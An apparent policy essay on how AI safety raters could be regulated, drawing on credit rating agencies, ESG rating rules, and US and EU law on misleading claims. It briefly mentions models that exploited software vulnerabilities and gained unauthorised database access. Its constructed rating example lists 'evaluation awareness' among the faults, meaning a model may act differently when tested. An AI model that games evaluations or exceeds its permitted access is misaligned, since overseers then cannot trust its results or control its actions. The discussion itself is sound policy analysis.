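When certifiers compete, each relaxes its standard. Two settle at just over half the standard a single certifier would keep, and five settle at a quarter. As the standard falls, weaker projects get the label.

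A much simpler calculation gives similar numbers and shows what they depend on. Suppose there are *n* raters. Each one's income rises in proportion to the standard that readers believe it keeps, and its costs rise with the square of its actual standard. Readers form their belief partly from the rater's own record, with weight λ, and partly from the average of the whole field, with weight 1 − λ. A rater that raises its standard by one point then gets credit for only λ + (1 − λ)/*n* points, so it settles at that fraction of what a lone rater would choose:

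standard, relative to a lone rater = λ + (1 − λ)/*n*

If readers can't tell raters apart, λ is 0. Two raters then settle at 50% and five at 20%, close to the figures Glavas reports. If λ is 0.5, five raters settle at 60%. If λ is 1, competition does no harm. The calculation leaves out rated parties who shop for a lenient rater, which would push standards lower.

How much this matters for AI depends on the rater. A company that developers pay to test their models is roughly in the position of a green-bond certifier. The Future of Life Institute and SaferAI differ because nobody pays them for a passing rating. They also publish under their own names, so λ should be well above 0. It may still be some way below 1, since reporters overlooked the difference between two harnesses run by the same evaluator. The quarter and the half come from a model, and nobody has measured them among real raters.

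In Glavas's model, standards rise when investors learn faster which certifier was right. This is a problem for AI safety, where there is little to learn from. A credit rating is clearly tested by whether the borrower defaults. AI incidents do now happen, and Singer and colleagues mention models that exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. But a break-in tests a rating only if the rating implied something about break-ins, and a grade for refusing harmful chat requests does not.

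*Reputation and institutional certification as complementary trust mechanisms* (2026) models an online market in which sellers describe their own goods. A seller's reputation rises after a good sale and falls when a misrepresentation is detected. Honest sellers whose reputation starts too low can't build it up, because buyers don't believe them. Third-party certification gets them out of this position, and if the fee is low enough, no honest seller ends up in it. The model supports having certifiers, which might help a new, little-known AI developer, but it doesn't show what keeps certifiers honest.

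*Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion, using a model of a certifier that sells ratings containing random error. The certifier prefers more error, and its ratings can remain expensive and widely used. They still roughly separate above-average firms from below-average ones. If the model is right, having many customers doesn't prove that a rater's ratings are accurate.

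### What the law on misleading claims already covers

A new rule is worth having only if it adds to existing law, which already covers much of what developers say about themselves. The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. Leaving out an important fact can also be deceptive, and the FTC doesn't have to prove intent. A company must also have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it.

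States have similar laws, and Texas has used its own on an AI company. ProMarket describes how the state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, investigated whether a generative AI tool from Pieces Technology, a Dallas firm, was as accurate as the firm said. The tool summarises patients' records for hospitals, and Pieces had published a safety measurement of fewer than one "severe hallucination" per 100,000. Pieces maintained that the figure was accurate, and the case ended in a settlement in 2024. Under the settlement, Pieces must either define any such measure it advertises and disclose how it calculates it, or have an independent auditor substantiate it. Texas thus obtained a small rule about evaluation data without needing an AI statute.

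The FTC has also pursued raters. TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals to websites, settled charges in 2014 that it had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual checks it had promised. LendEDU, which ranked student loans and other financial products, settled charges in 2020 that it sold higher positions while calling its rankings objective. In both cases the FTC objected to what the rater had said about its procedure, so it didn't have to decide whether any particular website protected privacy or which loan was best.

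In the European Union, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits traders from misleading consumers. Even accurate information can break the rule if its presentation deceives people. The directive also bans some practices outright, such as displaying a quality mark without authorisation. But it protects only consumers, so a company that buys a chatbot for its staff must rely on a separate directive on misleading advertising.

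California's SB 53 of 2025 forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. A frontier developer is one that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain listed kinds. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation and apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. SB 53 also imposes reporting duties, which may help the state find out whether a statement was false.

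| Statement | FTC Act | EU unfair-practices directive | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer advertises its grade to consumers | Yes, if misleading | Yes, if misleading | Only for frontier developers, on catastrophic risk |
| A developer advertises its grade to companies | Yes, if misleading | No | Only for frontier developers, on catastrophic risk |
| A commercial rater hides payments from rated parties | Yes | Yes, if it misleads consumers | No |
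| A non-profit critic publishes a harsh grade | Generally no | Generally no | No |

Suppose the developer in the constructed example advertises its A grade. The FTC could act if the developer called the rater independent while paying it, or released a different variant from the one that earned the grade. The FTC would find it harder to act on the broken test items and the faulty scorer, because the developer has quoted the grade correctly and neither it nor the FTC would know about these faults without the logs. The FTC could argue that the safety claim lacked a reasonable basis, but it would first need a reason to investigate. Weak elicitation would be even harder to act on, since the developer can reply that the rater disclosed its method.

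The last row of the table differs from the others because a non-profit that gives a developer a D is usually just stating its view, whereas a developer that advertises a grade is selling something. The FTC Act mostly doesn't apply to non-profits, and a developer that objects to the grade would normally have to sue for defamation or a similar wrong.

### Grades as opinions

In the United States, such a lawsuit would have to overcome the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The closest cases concern credit ratings. In *Jefferson County School District v. Moody's*, a Colorado school district had hired other agencies to rate its bonds. While the bonds were on sale, Moody's published an unrequested comment that gave the district's debt a "negative outlook". Buyers backed out, and the district had to offer them a better deal. A federal appeals court ruled for Moody's in 1999 because "negative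 outlook" was too vague to prove false. The court did not rule out holding an agency liable if its opinion contained specific false facts.

Free speech law protects a safety grade more strongly than the statements about the data behind it, because the grade is harder to prove false. A "C+ for safety" is about as vague as a credit rating agency's "negative outlook", whereas somebody with the logs could disprove a factual claim such as "the model gave 40 unsafe answers to 1,000 requests".

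Even false statements of fact have some legal protection. *Consumer Reports* once wrote that instruments heard through a Bose loudspeaker tended to wander "about the room", when the reviewer had heard them move along the wall. Bose sued the magazine's non-profit publisher. In 1984 the Supreme Court ruled against Bose because the company had not shown that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. An AI evaluator that makes an honest mistake in a public report would probably have a similar defence if a large developer sued.

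Raters who sell to a small group have less protection. In *Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank v. Morgan Stanley* (2009), a federal judge in New York refused to treat certain credit ratings as protected opinion at that stage of the case, because the agencies had given them to a select group of investors rather than to the public. A confidential safety report for one corporate customer looks more like those ratings than like the Future of Life Institute's index.

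Disclosure rules are easier to defend in court than rules about method, at least for advertising. US courts usually let the government require advertisers to include factual, uncontroversial information that prevents deception. A rule requiring developers to name the harness when they advertise a score would have a good chance of surviving a court challenge, but a rule on how heavily a non-profit must weigh whistleblower protection probably would not. Other countries' constitutions may give legislators more room, though EU law on ESG ratings leaves the methods to the raters.

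### NewsGuard and the Federal Trade Commission

A government can pressure a rater even without a ratings law. In May 2025, the FTC demanded records from NewsGuard, which rates media outlets. Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Drops NewsGuard Probe After Yearlong Dispute* (2026) reports that the demand was 21 pages long and covered records back to the company's founding in 2018. According to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*, the FTC wanted NewsGuard's methods, journalistic materials and communications. NewsGuard handed over more than 41,000 pages, then asked the FTC to drop the demand and sued in February 2026.

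The FTC presents its actions in the advertising industry as competition policy. In a notice about the merger of the advertising groups Omnicom and Interpublic, the FTC (2025) said that agencies had coordinated decisions not to advertise on certain sites. Its order stops Omnicom from withholding advertising because of a publisher's political or ideological viewpoint, unless an individual customer asks it to. If competing agencies did agree on a boycott, a competition authority can legitimately look into it.

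NewsGuard sees the order as a blacklist aimed at its ratings. The complaint by NewsGuard (2026) relies on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case in which the Supreme Court said it isn't the government's job to decide the right balance of private expression. NewsGuard also points to remarks Andrew Ferguson made before he became the FTC's chairman, in which he accused it of leading advertising boycotts. It denies favouring either political side. In its petition to the FTC, NewsGuard (2026) notes that the left-wing site Consortium News also sued over its rating, and that a federal court dismissed the case.

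In April 2026 the FTC (2026) and a group of states took action against other large advertising agencies. The Press Freedom Tracker reports that the resulting settlement bars Dentsu, WPP and Publicis from steering advertisers' money according to "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics" unless the advertisers explicitly request it. The FTC then withdrew its demand for NewsGuard's records, saying the settlement had resolved the matter. NewsGuard gained little from this, because the settlement restricts how more of its potential customers can use its ratings.

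Judge Dabney Friedrich refused to issue a preliminary injunction against the FTC because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm, and NewsGuard appealed. In June it argued that the agency was restricting its speech by imposing a financial burden (MLex, 2026, *NewsGuard tells US appeals court FTC seeks to restrict speech through probe*). The FTC replied that neither the withdrawn demand nor the merger settlement had caused irreparable harm (Perlman, 2026, *FTC Tells DC Circ. No Harm From Dropped NewsGuard Probe*). At the latest reported hearing, on 6 October 2026, appeal judges questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about the harm (Perlman, 2026, *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*). Whether the FTC violated the First Amendment remains undecided.

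Media Matters, a liberal media watchdog, also received an FTC demand but fared better. Chen and Moore (2025), in *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission*, record that Judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked the demand with an injunction in August 2025, after finding that the FTC had probably retaliated against protected speech. In The National Memo's *Fight, Don't Fold*, the group's president says that the FTC later settled and promised not to issue a similar demand, though he is describing his own side's win.

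These disputes suggest that a regulator may still face free-speech problems if it regulates only the data behind ratings and leaves the ratings alone. The FTC's demand to NewsGuard was largely for the material behind its ratings. A rule requiring every rater above a certain size to keep the same short list of records would be much harder to use as punishment than an open-ended demand to one rater whom officials dislike.

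### What a licence would do to unpaid raters

A licensing law would have to define who counts as a rater. A definition covering anyone who publishes a score or rank for AI models using a stated method would include METR, the academics who ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, and perhaps the LessWrong author. Unlike companies that charge for ratings, academics and volunteers couldn't pass on the cost of a licence, and some would probably stop publishing.

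The certifier model supports an argument for licensing. If the standard with five raters is a quarter of what it would be with one, a government could raise it by licensing fewer raters. Glavas instead proposes a public record of how raters perform and a minimum standard for the data they use. Restricting entry would remove the variety that Edmans values, and if only one rater were licensed, no other rater could correct what it missed.

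Licensing also lets officials put pressure on a licence holder by threatening to revoke its licence, even if they never do so. NPR's *U.S. Judge rules FCC violated ABC's free speech rights to please Trump* (2026) describes a preliminary ruling on the television network ABC, whose licences the Federal Communications Commission had begun to review early. Broadcast licences usually last eight years, and the government rarely takes them away. But Judge Loren AliKhan found that the early review was retaliation for speech, and that the possible loss of a licence was enough to chill a broadcaster "of ordinary firmness". ABC's lawyers said that the network had already changed what it aired. A small non-profit that needed a licence to publish safety ratings might well hesitate to fail a company that the government favours.

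In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court considered whether the financial regulator could stop a man from publishing investment newsletters after revoking his registration as an adviser. The Court held that the licensing law didn't cover newsletters that gave all subscribers the same general advice. It therefore didn't decide whether the ban violated the First Amendment, though three justices would have ruled that it did. A public safety index resembles these newsletters, while a test that a developer commissions for its own model is closer to personal advice.

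It would make more sense to base a rater's duties on its dealings with the developers it rates than on whether it is a non-profit. EU law on ESG ratings exempts non-profits in some cases, but non-profit status is a poor guide to independence. MLCommons and SaferAI are both non-profits, yet companies that MLCommons grades helped to build its test, and SaferAI graded a framework that it had helped to write. Any rater that takes a developer's money, or helps to write the policy it grades, would have to disclose this beside the grade. An academic who tests a public model without its developer's help would not have to register anything.

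## Credit ratings: the agency regulated, the opinion left free

Governments have more experience regulating credit rating agencies than any other kind of rater. A credit rating is an opinion, usually given in letters from AAA down to D, on how likely a company, government or other borrower is to repay its debt. Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch issue most of them. Before the financial crisis of 2008, the agencies gave high ratings to many securities backed by American home loans, and borrowers then defaulted on those loans in large numbers. US and EU laws now require close supervision of the agencies but forbid the supervisors to interfere with the ratings.

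### Who paid the agencies, and who chose them

The early agencies charged investors, which was hard to sustain because a subscriber could pass a rating on to somebody who hadn't paid. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) cites the observation that agencies began charging borrowers instead in the early 1970s, just as cheap photocopying spread. Under this arrangement, called *issuer-pays*, the borrower that issues a bond pays for its rating and everybody else reads it for free. In 2008, S&P charged most companies up to 0.0425% of the bond's value, with a minimum of $67,500. At the top rate, rating a $500 million bond would cost $212,500.

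An issuer benefits more from a high rating than from an accurate one, because a high rating lowers its borrowing costs. If it can choose its agency, it can ask several for a provisional rating and hire the most generous. This practice, called *ratings shopping*, inflates ratings even when every agency is honest. Suppose three agencies rate a bond independently, and each is equally likely to be one notch too low, exactly right or one notch too high. Their errors average zero, but the chance that at least one rating is too high is 19 in 27, or about 70%. If the issuer always publishes the highest of the three, its published rating is two-thirds of a notch too high on average. An AI developer that submits the best of five model variants benefits in the same way.

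Shopping for ratings was of little use to companies selling ordinary corporate bonds, because Moody's and S&P rated practically every bond sold to the American public, whether or not the company paid, and could do so from published accounts. *Structured products* were different. To make one, a bank pools thousands of loans and sells claims on the repayments in layers, and the safest layer is paid first. The bank that arranges the deal controls the loan data, so it could stop an agency from rating the deal by withholding that data. Becker and Milbourn cite theoretical work that predicts more shopping when products are complex, and more inflated ratings when many investors take ratings at face value.

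### A market that regulation created

Even investors who distrusted the agencies often needed their ratings. From 1975, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, used ratings from "nationally recognized" agencies to decide how much capital brokers had to hold. Other regulators copied the idea. By the 2000s, the capital a bank or insurer needed depended on the ratings of its securities, and some institutions could hold only *investment-grade* bonds, those rated BBB− or better.

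Ratings counted for these purposes only if they came from an agency the SEC recognised, and the SEC recognised few. Becker and Milbourn quote a 2008 speech in which Paul Atkins, then an SEC commissioner, noted that three agencies had more than 90% of the market. He pointed to a concern in Congress that the SEC had helped create this oligopoly.

A bank that bought a AAA security could hold less capital against it, so the rating was valuable whether or not it was accurate, and both the buyer and the seller gained from a generous grade. Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes Raymond McDaniel, then head of Moody's, complaining that "ratings quality has surprisingly few friends". Moody's revenue still rose from $457 million in 1997 to almost $2.3 billion in 2007.

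### What the law requires of an agency

The Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006 replaced the SEC's informal recognition with a registration procedure. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main US response to the crisis, added many duties, and the combined rules are in U.S. Code *§ 78o–7*. An American agency needs to register only if it wants official status. An agency based in the European Union must register under *Regulation (EC) No 1060/2009* (2009), unless it sells only private ratings to the people who order them. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) supervises registered agencies.

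Many of the duties concern conflicts of interest, though they leave in place the issuer-pays model, in which issuers pay for their own ratings. Analysts in the EU may not take part in fee negotiations, and their pay may not depend on how much revenue the rated companies bring in. In the US, at least half of an agency's directors must be independent, and if an analyst leaves to work for a company they helped rate in the previous year, the agency must check whether the conflict influenced the rating. In the EU, the issuer of a structured product must hire two unconnected agencies, and one agency may keep rating new products that repackage the same bank's securitised loans for no more than four years, with exceptions.

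Other duties concern disclosure. With each rating, an American agency must publish a form describing the data it used, the quality of that data, and the five assumptions that would change the rating most if they proved false. An EU agency that finds an error in its method must correct it, tell ESMA and the affected companies, and publish the error if it changed any ratings. Ratings shopping is not banned by these rules but is made visible, because EU agencies must also disclose which borrowers and securities they have reviewed for a preliminary rating, even if the issuer then chooses another agency.

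### The non-interference rule and its limits

Since 2006, US law has barred the SEC and the states from regulating "the substance of credit ratings" or the methods behind them. A similar EU rule applies to ESMA, the European Commission and national authorities, and the United Kingdom kept it in its own version of *Regulation (EC) No 1060/2009* after leaving the EU. EU banks can normally use a foreign agency's ratings to meet legal requirements only if the agency's home country prevents its own authorities from interfering with ratings.

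Free-speech law is one reason for such a rule in the US, but there are others. Agencies rate governments too, and a finance ministry that could dictate the method could raise its government's rating. A supervisor that approved a method would share the blame if the method failed, and investors might take its approval as a guarantee. Both jurisdictions forbid agencies from suggesting that the authorities endorse their ratings.

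Supervisors still have a good deal to do under the rule. EU agencies must validate their methods against experience, including by *back-testing* (comparing old ratings with what later happened). ESMA verifies that they do this, analyses the results and checks that the agencies take them into account, but it can't tell an agency which variables to use. The SEC can also act on bad results without prescribing a method. It may suspend or revoke an agency's registration for a class of securities if the agency lacks the resources to rate them with integrity, and in deciding this it must consider whether the agency's ratings have been inaccurate over a sustained period.

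Investors can also see how past ratings turned out. American agencies must publish their initial ratings and all later changes, including for withdrawn ratings, in a form that allows comparison between agencies. European agencies send their rating histories to CEREP, a public repository that ESMA has updated twice a year for more than a decade, according to Glavas. He notes that CEREP has coexisted comfortably with the non-interference rule. This makes sense, because a record of how often A-rated borrowers defaulted puts pressure on an agency without dictating its future ratings.

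### Taking ratings out of the rulebook

Dodd-Frank also tried to reduce the demand for credit ratings that regulation had created. It gave every federal agency a year to find the references to credit ratings in its regulations, and required each to replace them with another standard of creditworthiness. A bill that the House had passed in December 2009 contained a similar idea, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies and Their Regulation* (2010).

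The EU was more cautious. It told financial institutions not to rely "solely or mechanistically" on ratings, and aimed to delete references to them in EU law by 2020 if suitable alternatives existed. Many references survived, including in the capital rules for banks, because ratings are hard to replace once they are written into a rule.

*The Game Changer*, a study of corporate bonds, suggests that the American reform made third ratings less important. Companies near the boundary of investment grade sometimes bought a third rating, typically from Fitch, which could matter if Moody's and S&P had put them on opposite sides of that boundary. After Dodd-Frank, they were less likely to buy one, and third ratings had a much weaker effect on borrowing costs. Some of the earlier demand had apparently come from the rules rather than from investors who wanted a third opinion.

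### Giving the data to rival agencies

Most of these rules concern the agency or the published rating. SEC Rule 17g-5, as amended in 2009, also covers the data behind ratings of structured products. The agency that an arranger hires must keep a password-protected website listing every structured product it has begun to rate. As the SEC explains, each entry gives the type of product, the issuer, the starting date and the address of a second website, run by the arranger. Whenever the arranger gives information to the hired agency, it simultaneously posts that information on the second website. Other registered agencies can use the data to produce their own ratings.

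The SEC originally proposed letting academics, as well as other agencies, analyse a security while the hired agency was still rating it, but the final rule allows only registered agencies to do so. The SEC also exempted certain deals outside the United States, after hearing that foreign arrangers were mostly unaware of the requirement.

Kevin Duignan of Fitch welcomed the rule, saying it had eliminated "information arbitrage" between agencies, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Securitization Players Endorse Unsolicited Rating Requirement, Differ on Specifics* (2013). An arranger can no longer lawfully give one agency more data than another. But nobody pays the agencies that weren't hired, so they have little reason to spend weeks on a rival rating.

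Sharing data doesn't help much if the data are false. Dodd-Frank therefore also covers *due-diligence reports*, in which an outside firm checks a sample of the loans behind a security. Suppose the firm examines 400 of the 4,000 mortgages in a pool and finds overstated incomes in 60. Under the U.S. Code, the issuer or underwriter must publish the firm's findings and conclusions. The firm must also certify its review to any agency rating the deal, and the agency must publish the certificate with its rating. But the duty to publish applies only to reports that somebody has ordered, so an issuer that expects bad news may prefer not to commission one.

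### Two reforms that stalled

The most direct way to stop ratings shopping is to take the choice of agency away from the issuer. In May 2010, the Senate passed an amendment by Senator Al Franken that would have created a board to assign an agency to each new structured product. The final Dodd-Frank Act instead required the SEC to study the idea. The SEC published its study in 2012 and held a public discussion in 2013, but never created the board. EU lawmakers gave the Commission until 2016 to review other ways of paying agencies, but issuers still usually pay for ratings there too.

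If the board assigns rating work at random, a careless agency gets as much of it as a careful one. If the board rewards accuracy instead, it has to judge which agencies are accurate. That may take many years of defaults, and it comes close to judging the ratings themselves.

The other reform exposed rating agencies to liability for errors. Under US securities law, experts such as auditors can be liable for errors in the material they contribute to a bond's offering documents, and the issuer needs their written consent to include it. An SEC rule had exempted recognised rating agencies from both provisions until Dodd-Frank repealed it in July 2010. The large agencies promptly refused consent. This blocked public sales of many new asset-backed securities, because another SEC rule required their offering documents to disclose the ratings. Within days, SEC staff said they would not recommend action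 against issuers that left the ratings out, and they later extended this assurance indefinitely. The agencies can still be liable for ratings included with their consent, but they can avoid this liability by withholding consent.

### Did competition or regulation make ratings better?

Some critics think the regulation is the problem. Reason Foundation's *Unfinished Business* argues for abolishing registration so that analysts can compete on equal terms and become less biased towards issuers. The growth of Fitch offers a partial test of whether competition reduces this bias.

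In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Its average share in real estate rose from 17% in 1995–2000 to 42% in 2001–06, but in air, water and road transport and pipelines it rose only from 12% to 15%. Becker and Milbourn used these differences to test whether ratings from Moody's and S&P got better or worse where Fitch became a stronger competitor.

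As Fitch's market share grew, the ratings got worse on all three measures. They moved closer to AAA, matched bond yields less well and predicted default less accurately. The default test used only S&P's ratings. In one version, when Fitch's share was low (at the 25th percentile), companies rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as investment-grade companies. When its share was high (at the 75th), they were 2.2 times as likely.

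Becker and Milbourn checked whether Fitch had grown fastest in industries where defaults were already hard to predict, and found that accounting data predicted default no worse where Fitch was strong. They also controlled for industry and year, and repeated the analysis with market shares predicted from 1995 data. They think competition reduced the future profits from a good reputation, which gave the older agencies less reason to protect their reputations. Their explanation resembles the certifier model Glavas describes, in which standards fall as competitors enter.

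Their result is disputed. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings*, re-examined the effect of Fitch's market share and found no link with the level of ratings after accounting for unobserved differences between industries. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers ratings of governments from 2000 to 2016, found that ratings from S&P and Moody's were higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after DBRS, a smaller agency, did. All of these studies leave out structured products, where the worst failures of 2008 occurred. They give little reason to expect that more competition would be enough to make ratings accurate.

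The evidence on regulation isn't encouraging either. The Dodd-Frank Act greatly increased the agencies' exposure to liability, but in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, Dimitrov, Tang and Palia (2014) found no evidence that it made corporate bond ratings more accurate. Instead, agencies gave lower ratings and more false warnings, meaning low ratings for borrowers that didn't then default. An agency that fears punishment for generous ratings can protect itself by rating every borrower more harshly. According to the study's figures as reported in Reason's *Fed Regs Fail* (2015), agencies rated bonds below investment grade 20% more often than before the Act and gave nearly twice as many false warnings, while stock and bond prices reacted about half as much to a downgrade.

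The data for that study run from 2006 to 2012, so the financial crisis falls in the middle of the comparison. They also end before 2014, when the SEC adopted many of its detailed rules under the Act. The study therefore mostly tests the threat of liability, and is much weaker evidence against the disclosure rules. The sovereign study is more favourable to regulation, since it suggests that regulatory pressure weakened the agencies' tendency to inflate ratings to win business.

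*The Impact of Dodd-Frank on Credit Ratings and Bond Yields* (2018) found that S&P's ratings of US state governments, by contrast, became higher and more stable after the Act. It is hard to establish whether they also became more accurate, because states almost never default.

Harsher corporate ratings also hurt borrowers. Arthur and Rabarison (2021), in *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk*, found that low-rated companies cut their borrowing and investment after the Act, compared with similar companies that had no rating.

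One part of Dodd-Frank may have made credit ratings worse by restricting the agencies' access to data. Regulation FD stops companies from giving important news to selected outsiders before the public, and the Act removed the agencies' exemption from it. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Dodd-Frank's Revision to Reg FD Affects the Timing of Credit Rating* (2017) describes a study that found downgrades became less timely after the change. Oxford Law Blogs' *Revision of Regulation FD under the Dodd-Frank Act* (2017) explains that they were more likely to come after earnings announcements. The agencies argue that the change was unlikely to affect their access to private information. If the study is right, though, a rater can lose accuracy when it has to work from public documents, as the Future of Life Institute and SaferAI mostly do.

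### What carries over to AI

The most obvious parallel is the issuer-pays model, in which debt issuers pay the agencies that rate their debt. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) calls it the closest analogy to AI companies funding their own evaluators. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* raises the same concern about proposals in which developers choose and pay their verifiers.

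Whether ratings shopping would follow depends on what outsiders can see. Anyone can test a public chatbot and publish a harsh grade, much as anyone can rate a company from its published accounts. But a developer that controls access to a model's internal test results, or to the model with its outer filters switched off, can keep out an evaluator it expects to be strict, much as an issuer can withhold the loan files behind a structured product.

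AI safety grades also have much less legal weight than credit ratings had before 2008, so governments can still avoid creating artificial demand for them.

Investors can check credit ratings against defaults, though slowly, because agencies rate many bonds ten or twenty years before they mature. The analogy fails here because AI safety ratings have no comparably frequent outcome to check against. Suppose an index covers nine companies, and each has an independent 5% chance of a catastrophic incident in a given year. The chance that none of them has one is 63%. If each company's risk were 1%, it would be 91%. A year without an incident is the most likely result in both cases, so it is weak evidence of whether the companies deserved an A or an F.

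Narrower grades would be easier to check. A grade for refusing harmful requests could be compared with the share of harmful answers the chatbot gives to real users. But normally only the developer has those records, and it can update the chatbot after the rater has tested it. Without agreed outcomes, an AI version of CEREP could record old grades, revisions and corrected errors, but it couldn't show which rater had been right.

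### The constructed rating under credit-rating rules

The table shows how a government could apply similar rules to the rater that gave the model an A for its score of 96%. It separates the rules on the rater itself, including what it must disclose, from a rule like 17g-5, which would give rival raters access to the logs.

| Fault | Rules on the agency | Logs for rival raters |
|---|---|---|
| Broken test items | Only if the rater finds them itself | Yes, if a rival reads the requests |
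| Faulty scoring | Only if the rater finds it itself | Yes, if a rival rereads the answers |
| Weak elicitation | In part, if the rater lists "one attempt per request" as a main assumption | No, since a rival would have to rerun the test |
| Selective reporting | Only if the rater itself saw all five variants | No, if the developer tested the other four in private |
| Evaluation awareness | No | Only if the model mentions the test |
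| Poor construct validity | No, without outcomes for back-testing | In part, if a rival sees that the requests don't suit agents |
| Conflict of interest | Yes | No |

The rules on the agency would cover the developer's payment to the rater. A requirement to publish any outside review of the logs could help expose the first two faults if somebody ordered such a review. A rival rater that removed the 100 garbled requests and rescored the remaining answers would get 91.1% and could publish a B. The non-interference rule would prevent the supervisor from ordering the first rater to change its A, though the rater would have to correct any error it acknowledged in its method.

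## ESG ratings: the score regulated, the data left out

Investors buy ESG (environmental, social and governance) ratings from firms that study how companies treat the environment, their workers and their shareholders. They also buy the underlying data, such as figures on emissions, staff turnover or lawsuits. *Regulation (EU) 2024/3005* (2024), which has applied since 2 July 2026, requires raters to seek authorisation but does not cover firms that sell only data, although EU legislators knew that investors rely on both. This makes the regulation the closest precedent for a government deciding what to do about AI safety ratings.

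The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2023) put the number of ESG raters operating in the EU at 59. A few were large and mostly foreign, and the rest were mostly small and European. The report cites a survey by the asset manager Ninety One, in which 88% of investment professionals used outside ESG ratings. EU capital rules for banks and insurers refer to credit ratings, but no law required anyone to use an ESG rating. The EU regulated ESG ratings even though they lacked that legal weight.

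### What counts as a rating

Article 3 defines an ESG rating as an opinion, a score or a mixture of the two about a company, a financial product or a public body. It can concern the rated party's ESG record, the risks it faces or its effects on the world. It must be based on an established methodology and a defined ranking system of rating categories. It counts as a rating whatever the seller calls it, and even if an algorithm produces it without an analyst. A scale with only two positions, positive and negative, is enough.

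A rating differs from data in having a ranking system, and adding one can be a very small step. Suppose a firm estimates that a cement maker emits two million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. The estimate may involve dozens of debatable assumptions, but it is data, and the firm needs no authorisation to sell it. If the firm then labels every company above one million tonnes a "high emitter" under a published method, it is issuing ratings. The regulation applies to the firm only once it adds the label, even though most of the judgement went into the estimate.

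Article 2(2) contains a long list of exclusions. Four of them matter most for a comparison with AI:

| Point | What falls outside the regulation | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| (e) | Publishing or distributing data on environmental, social and human rights, or governance factors | The data do not result in a rating (recital 18) |
| (o) | Ratings developed only for accreditation or certification | They do not target investment or financial analysis or decisions |
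| (p) | Labels for companies, financial instruments or financial products | The label does not involve disclosing a rating |
| (q) | Ratings from non-profits for non-commercial purposes | The non-profit does not charge rated parties for reporting data or getting a rating through its platform, or users for access |

The recitals, the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law, add that non-profits should still try to follow the transparency rules. They also say the regulation doesn't apply to individual academics and journalists who publish ratings non-commercially. A rater based outside the EU needs permission only if it distributes its ratings to EU clients by subscription or some other contract, so an American firm that only posts free ratings on its website doesn't need permission.

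### What an authorised rater has to do

A rater based in the EU must apply for authorisation to ESMA, the authority that also supervises credit rating agencies. Firms already in the market had until 2 November 2026 to apply. According to Glavas, the list of notifications ESMA published in July includes Sustainalytics, MSCI, Sustainable Fitch, Clarity AI and EthiFinance. Small raters can register instead and follow a shorter set of rules for up to three years. ESMA can inspect a rater's offices, suspend its authorisation or fine it up to 10% of its annual turnover.

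Article 16 bars a rater from consulting, issuing credit ratings, or auditing companies' accounts and sustainability reports. It may offer banking, insurance or investment services if it takes precautions, and financial benchmarks if ESMA approves. Glavas thinks that separating ratings from the sale of services to rated companies removes the most damaging conflict of interest in the market. But the ban applies to the rater's own legal entity, so a sister company in the same group can still advise the companies the rater grades, unless ESMA finds the conflict is badly managed. A company may still pay for its own rating.

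Many of the other duties concern disclosure. Annex III requires a rater to publish an outline of its method, along with its data sources, use of estimates, known limitations, owners, payment model and main conflicts of interest. The rater must also state whether a rating measures the risks a company faces or the company's effects on the world. These can differ greatly. For example, a chain of beach hotels may pollute little but face a large risk from rising seas. A rater that combines environmental, social and governance grades into one must publish the weights. Subscribers and larger rated companies get further details, such as the indicators used for each factor.

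A rater that lets a subscriber publish a rating must also ensure that a link to these disclosures, the public part of Annex III, accompanies the rating. A similar rule for AI might have kept the name of the harness beside GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% score on ARC-AGI-3.

Raters must keep their working papers for at least five years, in a form that would let somebody replicate the rating, and ESMA can examine them. Raters must also take measures to ensure that their information is of sufficient quality and comes from reliable sources. The regulation therefore covers the data behind a rating, but not an emissions dataset that a bank buys to calculate its own internal scores, even if a rater uses the same dataset.

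### A right to check the facts

A rater must notify a company at least two full working days before first issuing a rating of it. The company can then ask, free of charge, for the data the rater collected, estimated or calculated about it, and can point out factual errors. Recital 12 describes this as purely a fact-checking tool that must not influence the method or the result.

The right is useful, but it will tend to push ratings upwards. Suppose data errors make a third of companies' scores three points too high and another third three points too low, while the rest are correct. The errors average zero. If only the companies whose scores are too low complain, and the rater corrects those scores, the average score ends up one point too high.

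The developer in the constructed rating would be in the same position. It would look through the 40 answers the scorer flagged as unsafe and dispute any it considered harmless. It would have no reason to mention the 100 garbled requests or the 40 unsafe answers the scorer had missed. If the developer checked the rating, the 96% would therefore either stay the same or rise.

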